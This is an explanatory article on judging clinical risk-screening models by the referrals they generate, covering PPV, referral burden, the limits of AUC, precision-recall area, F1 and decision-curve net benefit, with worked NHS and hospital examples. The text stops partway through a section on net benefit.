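# Evaluating clinical risk-screening models by the referrals they cause: thresholds, positive predictive value and the limits of AUC

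## How a risk score becomes a referral

A clinical risk-screening model uses information such as age, smoking history, blood results or pulse to give a person a score, which should rise with the chance that they have a disease or will develop one. Health services use the score to decide who gets follow-up, such as a scan, a specialist appointment or a bedside check. Some models are points systems that staff can add up on paper. Others are regression equations or machine-learning systems that run inside the electronic health record. Researchers usually judge them by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a model ranks people with the disease above people without it. A clinic that adopts a model also needs to know how many people it will have to follow up and how many of them will turn out to be ill.

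### From score to diagnosis

In England's national lung cancer screening programme, NHS staff invite people aged 55 to 74 who have ever smoked to a lung health check, which mostly takes place by telephone, and enter their answers into two risk models. Anyone whose estimated risk of lung cancer reaches 1.51% over six years on one model, or 2.5% over five years on the other, qualifies for a low-dose CT scan. Each cut-off is an operating threshold, the score at or above which the service flags a person for follow-up. A radiologist then reads the scan. People with a negative result wait two years for the next round, while those with an indeterminate nodule come back for repeat scans at three and twelve months. A suspicious finding goes to a review meeting and then to a lung cancer service, which confirms the disease or rules it out.

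People drop out at every step. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of the NHS England Lung Cancer Screening Programme over 5 years*, counted 2,510,092 invitations up to March 2025 and 1,229,714 completed health checks. Of the people checked, 584,095 scored above a model's threshold, and 528,686 of them had a first scan. Of the 55,409 who did not, 27,236 cancelled or failed to attend, 13,231 met an exclusion criterion, and 14,942 had no scan on record for unknown reasons. By then the programme had diagnosed 7,193 lung cancers, about three quarters of them at stage 1 or 2. That is 1.4% of the people scanned. This probably understates the share of flagged people who will develop the disease, since the models predict cancer over five or six years and many participants had not yet reached their second round. By mid-2026 Pulse, a magazine for British doctors, was reporting more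 than 3.3 million invitations and over 800,000 people scanned.

Scoring a patient costs little, at most the price of a phone call, and almost nothing where software works from existing records. Spending rises once the model flags someone, because staff have to perform the scan, read it and see the patient, who also has to wait for the answer. WHO's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022) lists the harms a false alarm can cause: anxiety, unnecessary investigations, sometimes a bill for them, and complications such as a perforated bowel after a colonoscopy. When the model misses a disease, the reassuring result can lead patients or their doctors to ignore symptoms. Even a correct flag can do harm if it leads to treatment for a cancer that would never have troubled the patient.

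Screening competes with patients who already have symptoms for scanners, endoscopy lists and specialists, and WHO warns that these patients' care can suffer as a result. Lee and colleagues report that lung screening in England put some pressure on existing services and required more surgical and oncology capacity. The government has acknowledged that the programme will cost £270 million a year at full rollout.

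### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

Once a service sets an operating threshold, everyone it scores falls into one of four groups. The model flags true positives, who have the disease, and false positives, who do not. It does not flag false negatives, who have the disease, or true negatives, who do not. The standard measures of a yes/no flag are ratios calculated from the sizes of these groups.

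Suppose a service scores 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The prevalence, the share of the screened group that has (or will develop) the disease, is 1%. The service is considering two thresholds for the same model, a lower one (A) and a higher one (B).

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
| True positives | 80 | 50 |
| False negatives | 20 | 50 |
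| False positives | 990 | 198 |
| True negatives | 8,910 | 9,702 |
| People flagged | 1,070 | 248 |
| Positive predictive value | 7.5% | 20% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Number needed to evaluate | about 13 | about 5 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 80 of 100 at A and 50 of 100 at B. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 8,910 of 9,900 at A and 9,702 of 9,900 at B. Both describe groups defined by their final diagnosis, which nobody knows when the score appears. A doctor who sees a flag needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have, or will develop, the condition. For this reason, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues consider predictive values more clinically relevant than sensitivity and specificity (*Performance evaluation of predictive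 AI models to support medical decisions*, 2024).

The number needed to evaluate, 1 divided by the PPV, is the number of flagged people staff must follow up to find one case. It is about 13 at threshold A and about 5 at threshold B. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who don't have the condition. It is high at both thresholds but is little help in judging the model here, because it would be 99% even if the service flagged nobody.

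Moving from B to A finds 30 more cases and sends 822 more people for follow-up. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harms and benefits of follow-up and the capacity to provide it.

That capacity has to cover the referral burden, the number of follow-up assessments a threshold generates per period, including both true and false positives. If the service scores its 10,000 people over a year, threshold A produces about 21 assessments a week and threshold B about 5. The burden can't be calculated from PPV alone, because a service that scores ten times as many people has ten times the burden at the same PPV. Hospitals do a similar calculation for alerts. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, which examined a British early warning score, multiplies the share of scores at or above the threshold by the number of scores staff take per 100 patients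 per day.

*Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* estimates the effect of adding an extra trigger, an extreme reading on any one vital sign, on a 24-bed ward for older patients. The trigger would catch about one more true event every ten days but raise about 14 more alarms, 13 of them false.

PPV also depends heavily on prevalence. The formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

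At threshold A, the positive predictive value is 0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.099), or 7.5%. False positives (0.099) far outnumber true positives (0.008) because 99% of the people scored are healthy.

Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a risk model for ovarian tumours, on 894 women with a tumour, 434 of whom had cancer. At a threshold of 10% risk, it flagged 578 women, 414 of them correctly. Its specificity was only 64%, far lower than threshold A's, but its PPV was 72% because nearly half of the women had cancer. At 1% prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV under 3%.

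The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a model's sensitivity on the vertical axis against 1 minus its specificity on the horizontal axis, at every possible threshold. Threshold A sits 10% across and 80% up, and threshold B sits 2% across and 50% up. The AUC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. If straight lines join the bottom-left corner of the plot to B, B to A, and A to the top-right corner, the area under them is about 0.87. The AUC takes no account of prevalence, and it is the same whether the service uses threshold B and follows up 248 people or uses threshold A and follows up 1,070.

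Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. Among people with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should have or develop the disease. A model can rank people well and still be badly calibrated, which matters when a service sets its threshold as a level of risk. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) describe two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk that other researchers had tested on 2 million British patients. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC than QRISK2-2011 (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20% risk, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, while QRISK2-2011 would select 110.

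### Three settings and the unit of counting

Health services use risk scores for people without symptoms, people who see a doctor about symptoms, and patients in hospital. The definitions above apply to all three groups, but a PPV that is reasonable for one can be poor for another.

Screening in the strict sense concerns the first group. The British government's guide *NHS screening explained* defines it as identifying apparently healthy people who may have an increased chance of a disease, and compares the test to a sieve that most people pass through. Prevalence is usually low, so false positives tend to outnumber cases, as they do at both thresholds in the example. Programmes also test very large numbers of people, and a companion guide, *The pros and cons of screening*, notes that the impact of incorrect results can add up quickly.

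Triage starts when a patient reports a symptom, such as a cough or a lump, and a clinician must decide whether it warrants an urgent referral. *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* (Nicholson, Funston and colleagues, 2025) explains that most UK guidelines use a risk threshold based on the PPV of signs and symptoms. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, chose 3% for urgent suspected-cancer referrals in adults. Few of its earlier recommendations had corresponded to a PPV below 5%. The guideline group wanted a lower threshold to improve diagnosis, and weighed that against the financial costs and clinical drawbacks of referring more people. Decision analysts would call the 3% figure a threshold probability, the lowest risk of disease at which the follow-up action is judged worth taking.

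About 6% of urgent suspected-cancer referrals in England end in a cancer diagnosis, according to Cancer Research UK's *Variation in performance on the Faster Diagnosis Pathway* (2025). This is consistent with a referral threshold of 3%, because the threshold is the minimum risk for referral and the average risk among everyone above it should be higher.

A model can also sort people after referral. *Real-World Validation of PinPoint Blood Tests in the NHS* reports on machine-learning blood tests in 16,481 patients whom doctors had already referred urgently. For the five tests that performed well enough to be useful, putting the 10% of patients at highest risk first would cut the number of patients who need investigation to find each cancer by a factor of 2.6 to 6.1. A low score may move someone who has already sought help for symptoms later in the queue, so a missed case means a delayed diagnosis.

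Hospital alerts differ because the model scores the same patient repeatedly. Early warning scores combine vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure to predict deterioration. In *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) put the rate of deterioration at about 0.02 events per patient-day. They argue that a PPV below 50%, generally unacceptable in a classic diagnostic test, may be tolerable here because the follow-up is a brief assessment and the event can be fatal. A PPV of 20% means five bedside assessments per event detected, a much smaller burden than five biopsies.

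When patients are scored repeatedly, prevalence and PPV also depend on the unit counted. A ward with 0.02 deteriorations per patient-day and an average stay of five days has roughly one deterioration for every ten admissions, so the prevalence is 2% per patient-day or about 10% per admission. Similarly, the English lung screening programme's yield is 1.4% per person scanned but 0.9% per scan, counting all of the roughly 779,000 scans its participants had, including surveillance and later rounds.

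Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model in two ways, using 31,951 hospitalisations around Boston. The model is part of an electronic record system and recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, occurred in 3.3% of the hospitalisations. The team first took one score per hospitalisation: the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. The PPV was 14.5%, or six false alerts for every true one, and the AUC was 0.86. Then, with the same model and alert threshold, they went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score of the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight.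 The PPV fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one, and the AUC fell to 0.62.

The gap arises partly because the first method uses hindsight to pick scores. It discards an alert that fires two days before a patient develops sepsis, even though a nurse would have had to respond to it. The lower figure may not be accurate either. Tuttle and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on their choice of time windows, and *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) argues that pooling every time point may also misestimate the PPV of an alert.

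Hospitals also let staff mute alerts temporarily. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct. To estimate its workload, a hospital would have to count the alerts that staff would see under the muting rule it plans to use.

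## What AUC measures and what it leaves out

The definition of AUC compares two randomly chosen people, i with the condition and j without it. Minus (2023), in *Evaluation of Prediction Performance Metrics in the Rare Event Setting*, writes this as:

AUC = P[f(Xᵢ) > f(Xⱼ) | Yᵢ = 1, Yⱼ = 0]

Here f(X) is the predicted risk for a person with characteristics X, and Y is 1 for people with the condition and 0 for everyone else. To estimate the AUC, researchers pair every case with every non-case and calculate the share of pairs in which the case has the higher predicted risk, counting ties as half. The size of the gap between the two predicted risks doesn't affect the AUC.

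### Counting pairs

Suppose a model assigns risks of 90%, 60% and 30% to three people with a disease, and 70%, 40%, 20% and 10% to four healthy people. Pairing each case with each healthy person gives 12 pairs. The first case ranks above all four healthy people, the second above three and the third above two, so the model orders 9 of the 12 pairs correctly and the AUC is 0.75. At a threshold of 50%, it flags two cases and one healthy person.

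| Change to the example | AUC | PPV at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 67% |
| Divide every risk by 100 | 0.75 | Nobody flagged |
| Ten times as many healthy people, with the same spread of risks | 0.75 | 17% |
| Four more healthy people, each with a risk of 5% | 0.88 | 67% |

Van Calster and colleagues show that AUC can't detect when a model's predicted risks are all too low. Their ovarian tumour model, ADNEX, has an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its risks by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, but no woman could then reach the 10% threshold for advanced surgery. ADNEX underestimated risk less severely in their data, where 23% more women had cancer than it predicted. Recalibrating the model could correct the risks, but it didn't change the AUC because it kept the women in the same order.

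The third row of the table shows why AUC doesn't depend on prevalence. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) confirmed this by simulation in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They created three models of different quality and tested each on datasets of 10,000 in which 1%, 10% or 50% were cases, repeating every combination 1,000 times. Each model's median AUC was the same at all three prevalences.

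This only holds if the extra healthy people resemble those already in the data. In the last row, the extra people are much easier to tell apart from the cases, so the AUC rises. Richardson and colleagues also saw the AUC rise when they added very low-scoring negatives to a real dataset on antibodies. They correctly argue that it should have risen, since the task had become easier, but a clinic would gain nothing from the improvement because the model would flag exactly the same people as before. A study that tests a lung cancer model on 25-year-olds as well as 65-year-olds could report a better AUC for this reason alone.

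AUC is defined without a threshold, but it can be calculated from an average over thresholds. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that AUC equals 1 minus the average false positive rate (1 minus specificity) when the threshold is set at each case's score in turn. In the example, the rates are 0%, 25% and 50%, which average 25%, so the AUC is 0.75. The threshold at 30% risk counts as much in this average as the threshold at 90%, although few services would use a threshold that flags half of all healthy people.

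The same is true of the model with thresholds A and B in the previous section. Its AUC is about 0.87, and 0.81 of that lies to the right of threshold A, where the model would flag more than 10% of healthy people. To reach 90% sensitivity in that region, the service would have to follow up more than 5,500 of the 10,000 people it scored. In *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, a 2026 editorial, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues call evaluation by overall AUC misleading because it treats all thresholds as equally relevant, which doctors never do.

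### From the ROC curve to PPV

To get a PPV, you need the prevalence as well as a point on the ROC curve. In the PPV formula given earlier, sensitivity × prevalence is the share of everyone screened who are true positives, and (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) is the share who are false positives. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that a flag is correct, with p for the prevalence:

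PPV ÷ (1 − PPV) = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)]

The last bracket is called the likelihood ratio. You can calculate it from the ROC plot by dividing the height of the operating point by its distance from the left-hand edge, but the plot doesn't show the prevalence.

Romero-Brufau and colleagues describe a case one of them encountered in the 1990s, when an 18-year-old blood donor received a letter about a reactive HIV test. The test had a sensitivity of almost 100% and a specificity of 99.5%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 200. But only about 1 in 5,000 female college students of that age had HIV, so the odds that the donor was infected were about 200 to 5,000, or a probability of 4%.

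When prevalence is low, small changes in specificity can change PPV a lot. Romero-Brufau and colleagues give the example of a warning score with 99% sensitivity on wards where 2% of patient-days include a deterioration. In 1,000 patient-days it would catch about 20 deteriorations. At 99% specificity it would also raise about 10 false alarms, for a PPV of 67%. Lowering specificity to 96% would increase the false alarms to about 39 and halve the PPV to about 33%. If the score had only this one threshold, its AUC would be the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the same change would lower it only from 0.99 to 0.975.

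AUC and PPV can also move in opposite directions. In *Predicting the uptake of long-term care allowance in Austria*, Famira-Mühlberger and Nowotny (2026) used health records to predict who would start receiving a care benefit. Over a year, 8.5% of their sample did, and the model had an AUC of 0.754 and a PPV of 13.6% at 80% sensitivity. Over a shorter window, only 0.74% did, and the AUC rose to 0.818 while the PPV fell to 1.7%. The short-term model ranked people better, but about 98 of every 100 people it flagged did not start receiving the benefit in that window.

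### Two warning scores with crossing curves

Romero-Brufau and colleagues illustrate the choice between models with two sample warning scores, Red and Blue. Red has the higher AUC, 0.93 against 0.88. At the thresholds they discuss, the scores would perform as follows on wards with 100 patients and two deteriorations a day:

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 70% |
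| PPV | 11% | 30% |
| Alerts per day, as published | 16 | 6 |
| Alerts per day, recalculated | 15.5 | 4.7 |

The recalculated figures are the deteriorations each score catches per day (1.7 for Red and 1.4 for Blue) divided by its PPV. Red's figure matches the published count, but Blue's doesn't, because the published six alerts a day would mean a PPV of about 23%, not 30%. If the sensitivity and PPV are right, Red raises 3.3 times as many alerts as Blue, compared with 2.7 times on the published counts.

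Red catches three more deteriorations every ten days but requires about 108 more bedside assessments, or 36 for each extra deterioration. A hospital with enough nurses might accept that. Romero-Brufau and colleagues prefer Blue because they expect Red's alerts to disrupt work on the ward and cause alarm fatigue. Raising Red's threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because its PPV never exceeds 11%.

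The table also implies that the two ROC curves cross. Blue has a false positive rate of about 3% at its threshold. At that rate Red could catch at most about 20% of deteriorations, because catching more would push its PPV above 11%. Blue's curve is therefore far above Red's on the left of the plot. Red can have the larger area only if its curve is above Blue's further right, where both scores raise more alarms.

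When curves cross, even equal AUCs can hide large differences. Richardson and colleagues simulated two models, one that was good at placing cases at the very top of the ranking and one that was poor at it. The score distributions they used give both models an AUC of 0.80. In a group of 10,000 people with 100 cases, the models would perform like this:

| | Good at the top | Poor at the top |
|---|---|---|
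| Cases found with 99 false positives | 32 | 4 |
| PPV at that threshold | 24% | 4% |
| Cases found with 990 false positives | 56 | 34 |
| False positives when finding 90 cases | about 6,500 | about 4,300 |

The first model would suit a clinic that could see 130 people, while the second would suit a programme that had to find 90% of cases and had the resources for either model.

### The dispute over rare diseases

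Many researchers have concluded that AUC is the wrong measure when a disease is rare. Adhikari, Normand and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting performance metrics for prediction with rare outcomes*, warn that it can mislead. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects it because even a low false positive rate can produce many false positives among the people flagged. Pinker (2018), in *Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers*, finds it unclear what an AUC of 95% means clinically for a deep learning model that predicted death within 24 hours.

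Van Calster and colleagues, writing for STRATOS, an international initiative on statistical methods, reply that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading". AUC measures discrimination, meaning how well a model separates people with the condition from people without it, and does so correctly whether the condition is common or rare. Their main argument is that critics confuse the rarity of a condition with the harm of errors. The harm of a missed case or a false alarm depends on the decision the model supports, not on the condition's prevalence. A rare disease may require a blood test or major surgery, and its prevalence doesn't show which.

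Leaving out prevalence is also practical, because the people who evaluate a test often don't know who will take it. Romero-Brufau and colleagues accept this for most diagnostic tests, but they object to AUC for warning scores because hospitals already know roughly how often their patients deteriorate. Minus adds that AUC doesn't require anyone to choose a threshold, which helps when people disagree about how much worse one kind of error is than the other. It also suits services that only want to offer limited help to the people at highest risk.

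Rare events might make estimates of AUC unreliable. In a thesis that led to Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025), *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, Minus tested this with simulations that varied the number of events and the event rate separately. The AUC estimates were poor when there were few events, but a low event rate did not make them worse if the number of events was moderately large. One suicide-risk dataset described in the thesis had over 10 million mental health visits, so it included more than 60,000 suicide attempts even though the attempt rate was only 0.62%.

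Richardson and colleagues also deny that the ROC curve hides anything. One point on their simulated curve corresponds to a PPV of 87% when there are nine non-cases for every case, and 39% when there are 99. Anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate the PPV from the point's coordinates. This argument defends the curve well but is weaker for the area under it, because a reader who sees only "AUC 0.80" can't recover the coordinates, and so can't tell whether the clinic will find 32 cases or 4.

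Most of the dispute is therefore about how people use AUC. Both sides agree that it doesn't depend on prevalence and can't show how many referred patients will have the disease. Van Calster and colleagues say that it "does not tell the full story" and that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful, which is close to Pinker's complaint. The published version of their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists AUC as essential to report, along with measures of calibration and clinical utility.

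Researchers disagree about how to choose between models. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC when nobody knows how a service will use the model, and for early cancer screening, where the priority is to miss few cases. Cabitza and colleagues recommend comparing models only within the range of thresholds that clinicians would consider. The Red and Blue scores support Cabitza and colleagues where a hospital knows its staffing limits, because choosing by overall AUC would lead the hospital to buy the score that raises three times as many alerts.

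A model's AUC can also change from one hospital to another, even though AUC does not depend on prevalence. Hospitals differ in their patients, standards of care and record-keeping, and these differences can make cases easier or harder to pick out. According to its lay abstract in Statistics Views, *Instability of the AUROC of clinical prediction models* (2025) examined 469 models that had been externally validated at least once, meaning the finished model was tested on people from another place, period or setting. The paper concludes that AUCs vary so much between validations that there is "great irreducible uncertainty" about a model's AUC in a new setting.

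### Precision-recall area

The most popular substitute for AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV (precision) against sensitivity (recall) at every threshold. Researchers usually estimate it by average precision, which is the mean of the PPVs found by setting the threshold at each case's score in turn. In the seven-person example the PPVs are 100%, 67% and 60%, so the average precision is 0.76. With ten times as many healthy people it drops to 0.43, although the AUC stays at 0.75. A model that ranks people at random has an average precision close to the prevalence, so an average precision of 0.2 is poor for a condition that affects 20% of people but may be very good for one that affects 1%.

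Average precision puts more weight on the top of the ranking. Swapping the healthy person at 70% with the case at 60% raises it by 0.11, while swapping the healthy person at 40% with the case at 30% raises it by 0.05. Either swap raises the AUC by the same amount, one pair in 12. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports both measures, arguing that a high AUC can coexist with low precision among the top-ranked patients.

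Van Calster and colleagues object that the precision-recall area has no clear interpretation and mixes discrimination with prevalence. They also consider it a serious flaw that the measure does not directly use true negatives, because one purpose of a medical model is to spare healthy people an intervention. Sofaer, Hoeting and Jarnevich (2019), in *The area under the precision‐recall curve as a performance metric*, see this omission as an advantage. In ecology, their field, researchers can inflate an AUC by including regions where a species could never live. The four easy healthy people in the first table have the same effect in a medical setting. They raised the AUC from 0.75 to 0.88 but would leave average precision at 0.76. This favours the precision-recall area, although a study could also avoid the problem by recruiting only people the service would screen.

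Because average precision emphasises top scores, it can also favour the wrong test. *Measuring the Model Prediction Performance for Rare Events* (Yuan, Su and Zhu, 2015) proposes average precision for screening and uses data from a trial in which about 42,700 women had both digital and film mammograms, each scored from 1 to 7 for suspicion of cancer. Calculated from the paper's counts, average precision is higher for film (0.17) than for digital (0.14), while AUC is slightly higher for digital (0.75) than for film (0.74).

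| | Film | Digital |
|---|---|---|
| Women scoring 5 or more | 116 | 109 |
| Cancers among them | 62 | 53 |
| Women scoring 3 or more | 3,349 | 3,394 |
| Cancers among them | 171 | 187 |

Film does better among the hundred or so most suspicious mammograms, which is enough to give it the higher average precision. But a programme that followed up only those women would miss more than 80% of the cancers. A programme that recalled everyone scoring 3 or more, about 8% of the women, would find 16 more cancers with digital than with film. These differences are small and could be due to chance.

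McDermott and colleagues also warn that choosing model changes by precision-recall area can be unfair to groups with lower prevalence. They simulated two groups, with prevalences of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly made whichever change to the model most improved either AUC or the precision-recall area. Using AUC improved ranking in both groups, while using the precision-recall area mostly helped the higher-prevalence group and, in one version of the experiment, worsened ranking within the other. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, but the bias grew as the gap in prevalence widened.

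They also searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is better when cases are rare. They found the claim in 424 papers, of which 167 gave no citation for it and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it.

The precision-recall area makes most sense where follow-up is expensive and only the highest-ranked candidates will get it. McDermott and colleagues give the example of choosing molecules for drug trials. A clinic with very few appointments is in a similar position, but if it knows how many people it can see, the PPV and sensitivity at the corresponding threshold are more useful than an average over all thresholds. Famira-Mühlberger and Nowotny find the precision-recall area most informative for comparing models of the same outcome, and advise against comparing it across settings with different prevalence.

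### Partial AUC and F1

Partial AUC is the area under only part of the ROC curve, such as the part with a false positive rate below 10%. Richardson and colleagues recommend it when only the top of the ranking matters because, like the full AUC, it doesn't depend on prevalence. It distinguishes their two simulated models, which have the same overall AUC. Below a 10% false positive rate, the average sensitivity is 45% for the model that is good at the top of the ranking and 18% for the other.

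Choosing the cutoff is difficult. Van Calster and colleagues argue that a minimum sensitivity or specificity has no basis in decision theory, because the tolerable level of either depends on prevalence and on the level of the other. A false positive rate of 10% limits PPV to about 9% at a prevalence of 1% and about 71% at a prevalence of 20%, even if the model finds every case. Richardson and colleagues chose 10% because it is customary in their field, the prediction of immune targets, but that custom doesn't justify using it in a clinic.

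A clinic's capacity for follow-up can provide a better place to cut the ROC curve. If the clinic can follow up 5% of the people it screens and the disease is rare, nearly everyone it follows up will be a false positive, so its false positive rate can't be much above 5%. Cutting the curve there excludes thresholds the clinic could never use. The remaining area still averages performance over many thresholds, but the clinic will use only one.

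F1 does use a single threshold. It is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, which works out as:

F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

*Practical guide to building machine learning-based clinical prediction models using imbalanced datasets* lists F1 among the common measures for imbalanced data. It explains that precision matters when a flag leads to an invasive procedure, and recall matters when screening for critical diagnoses. F1 combines the two but doesn't let the user decide which matters more in a given clinic.

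Of the 32 measures that Van Calster and colleagues assessed, only F1 failed both of their tests. The first test was whether a model with the correct risks gets the best expected score. F1 fails it at most clinically relevant thresholds, and when the team recalibrated ADNEX to make its risks more accurate, its F1 at the 10% threshold got worse. The second test was whether a measure either covers only statistical performance or properly accounts for how harmful each kind of error is. F1 does neither, since it leaves out true negatives and weights false positives and missed cases equally. It also changes if the analyst swaps the labels for disease and no disease. Cabitza and colleagues, who disagree with STRATOS about overall AUC, also criticise F1 as unstable between settings with different prevalence.

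In the earlier example of 10,000 people, F1 is 0.14 at threshold A and 0.29 at threshold B, so a team that maximised F1 would choose B. But A produces only about 26 more false positives for each extra case it finds, so a service that would accept 50 unnecessary follow-ups to find one more case should choose A.

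## Choosing a threshold from harms and benefits

Decision analysts start from the number of unnecessary follow-ups a service would accept to find one more case. They use this number to calculate the level of risk at which follow-up becomes worthwhile, and then to score the model.

### From harms and benefits to a level of risk

Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to refer a patient whose probability of disease is p. If the patient is ill, referral brings a benefit, B, compared with doing nothing. If the patient is well, it causes a harm, H, such as the discomfort, risk and expense of a needless investigation. The doctor doesn't know which is the case, so the sensible rule is to refer when the expected benefit is larger than the expected harm:

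p × B > (1 − p) × H

The two sides are equal when p is at the threshold probability:

Threshold probability = H ÷ (B + H)

If finding a case does nine times as much good as a needless referral does harm, the threshold probability is 1 ÷ (9 + 1), or 10%. At that risk, ten referrals produce on average one true positive and nine false positives, whose combined harm equals the benefit of finding the one case. A threshold of 5% means accepting up to 19 false positives per true positive, and NICE's 3% threshold for urgent cancer referrals means accepting up to about 32.

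Pauker and Kassirer developed this model for decisions about treatment. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the original version. It assigns a utility, a number for how good an outcome is, to each combination of disease or no disease and treatment or no treatment. B is the difference in utility treatment makes to a patient with the disease, so it is already net of side effects. H is the difference it makes to a patient without the disease.

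In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of a further test, which produces two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test only in between. Clinical risk-screening models usually select people for a test, so their threshold corresponds to the lower one. That threshold depends on the test's reliability and risks, and on the treatment that may follow. A safe, accurate scan therefore justifies a lower threshold than a risky biopsy.

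*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that lowers a person's risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a serious side effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of the people who take it. If the two events are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only when the risk of a heart attack is at least 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug were twice as effective, the threshold would be 5%. Djulbegovic and colleagues also divide the harm by the relative risk reduction, but then multiply the result by a number that represents the patient's values. For a patient who considers the side effect twice as bad as the heart attack, the threshold for the first drug would be 20%.

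Few doctors do this calculation. Djulbegovic and colleagues say this is because the results have typically seemed implausibly far from the thresholds doctors use in practice. They also point out that guidelines commonly class a five-year risk of a repeat blood clot as high if it is above 30% and low if it is 3% or less, although it isn't clear how those figures were calculated.

In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin avoid having to measure utilities by inferring how a patient weighs missed disease against unnecessary treatment from the risk at which the patient would choose treatment. Someone who would accept a biopsy only if the risk of cancer were at least 10% is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A researcher then needs only the validation data and a threshold to evaluate a model.

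### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit is the number of true positives per person screened, minus the number of false positives converted into true positives at the chosen exchange rate. With n for the number of people and t for the threshold probability:

Net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Van Calster and colleagues calculate it for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, as a guide to whether a woman needs advanced surgery or a more conservative operation. Of the 894 women, 414 were true positives and 164 were false positives at a threshold of 10%, where the exchange rate is 1 ÷ 9:

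(414 ÷ 894) − (164 ÷ 894) × (1 ÷ 9) = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.44

This net benefit is equivalent to finding 44 cancers per 100 women with no false positives. The highest possible net benefit is the prevalence, which is 0.49 in this group.

| Strategy at a 10% threshold | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced surgery if ADNEX risk is 10% or more | 414 | 164 | 0.443 |
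| Advanced surgery for every woman | 434 | 460 | 0.428 |
| Advanced surgery for no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ADNEX is far better than doing no advanced surgery but only slightly better than doing it on everyone, with a net benefit 0.014 higher. That difference looks more substantial when expressed as operations avoided. Compared with operating on everyone, ADNEX spares 296 women with benign tumours an advanced operation but misses 20 cancers. If each missed cancer counts as much as nine needless operations, the net gain is equivalent to avoiding 116 needless operations, or 13 per 100 women.

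Using a model also takes time and may require extra tests. To account for this, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many people a doctor would be willing to assess with a perfect model to find one case, then subtracting 1 divided by that number from the actual model's net benefit. If that number were below about 70, ADNEX would no longer have a higher net benefit than advanced surgery for everyone.

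A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability, with lines for the model, for acting on everyone and for acting on no one. Clinicians from several countries told Van Calster and colleagues that reasonable thresholds for ADNEX ranged from 5% to 40%. Over that range, the net benefit of giving everyone advanced surgery falls from 0.46 to 0.14, because each needless operation counts for more as the threshold rises. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than giving advanced surgery to everyone or to no one across the whole range.

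Vickers and colleagues use a hypothetical group of men with raised PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. One in ten has a high-grade cancer, and all of the men would usually have a biopsy. At a 10% threshold, using a model with an AUC of 0.79 would be equivalent to avoiding about 40 needless biopsies per 100 men without missing any high-grade cancers. The model would miss some, but the figure of 40 already subtracts nine biopsies for each one. Biopsying everyone would be better only at thresholds below 2% or 3%, which they consider hard to justify for a painful procedure that can cause sepsis. They end their plot at 20% because they think it would be unreasonable to demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. Some published curves extend beyond the range of thresholds that makes clinical sense.

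### How PPV and calibration determine net benefit

Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, rewrites net benefit in terms of PPV:

Net benefit = flagged share × (PPV − t) ÷ (1 − t)

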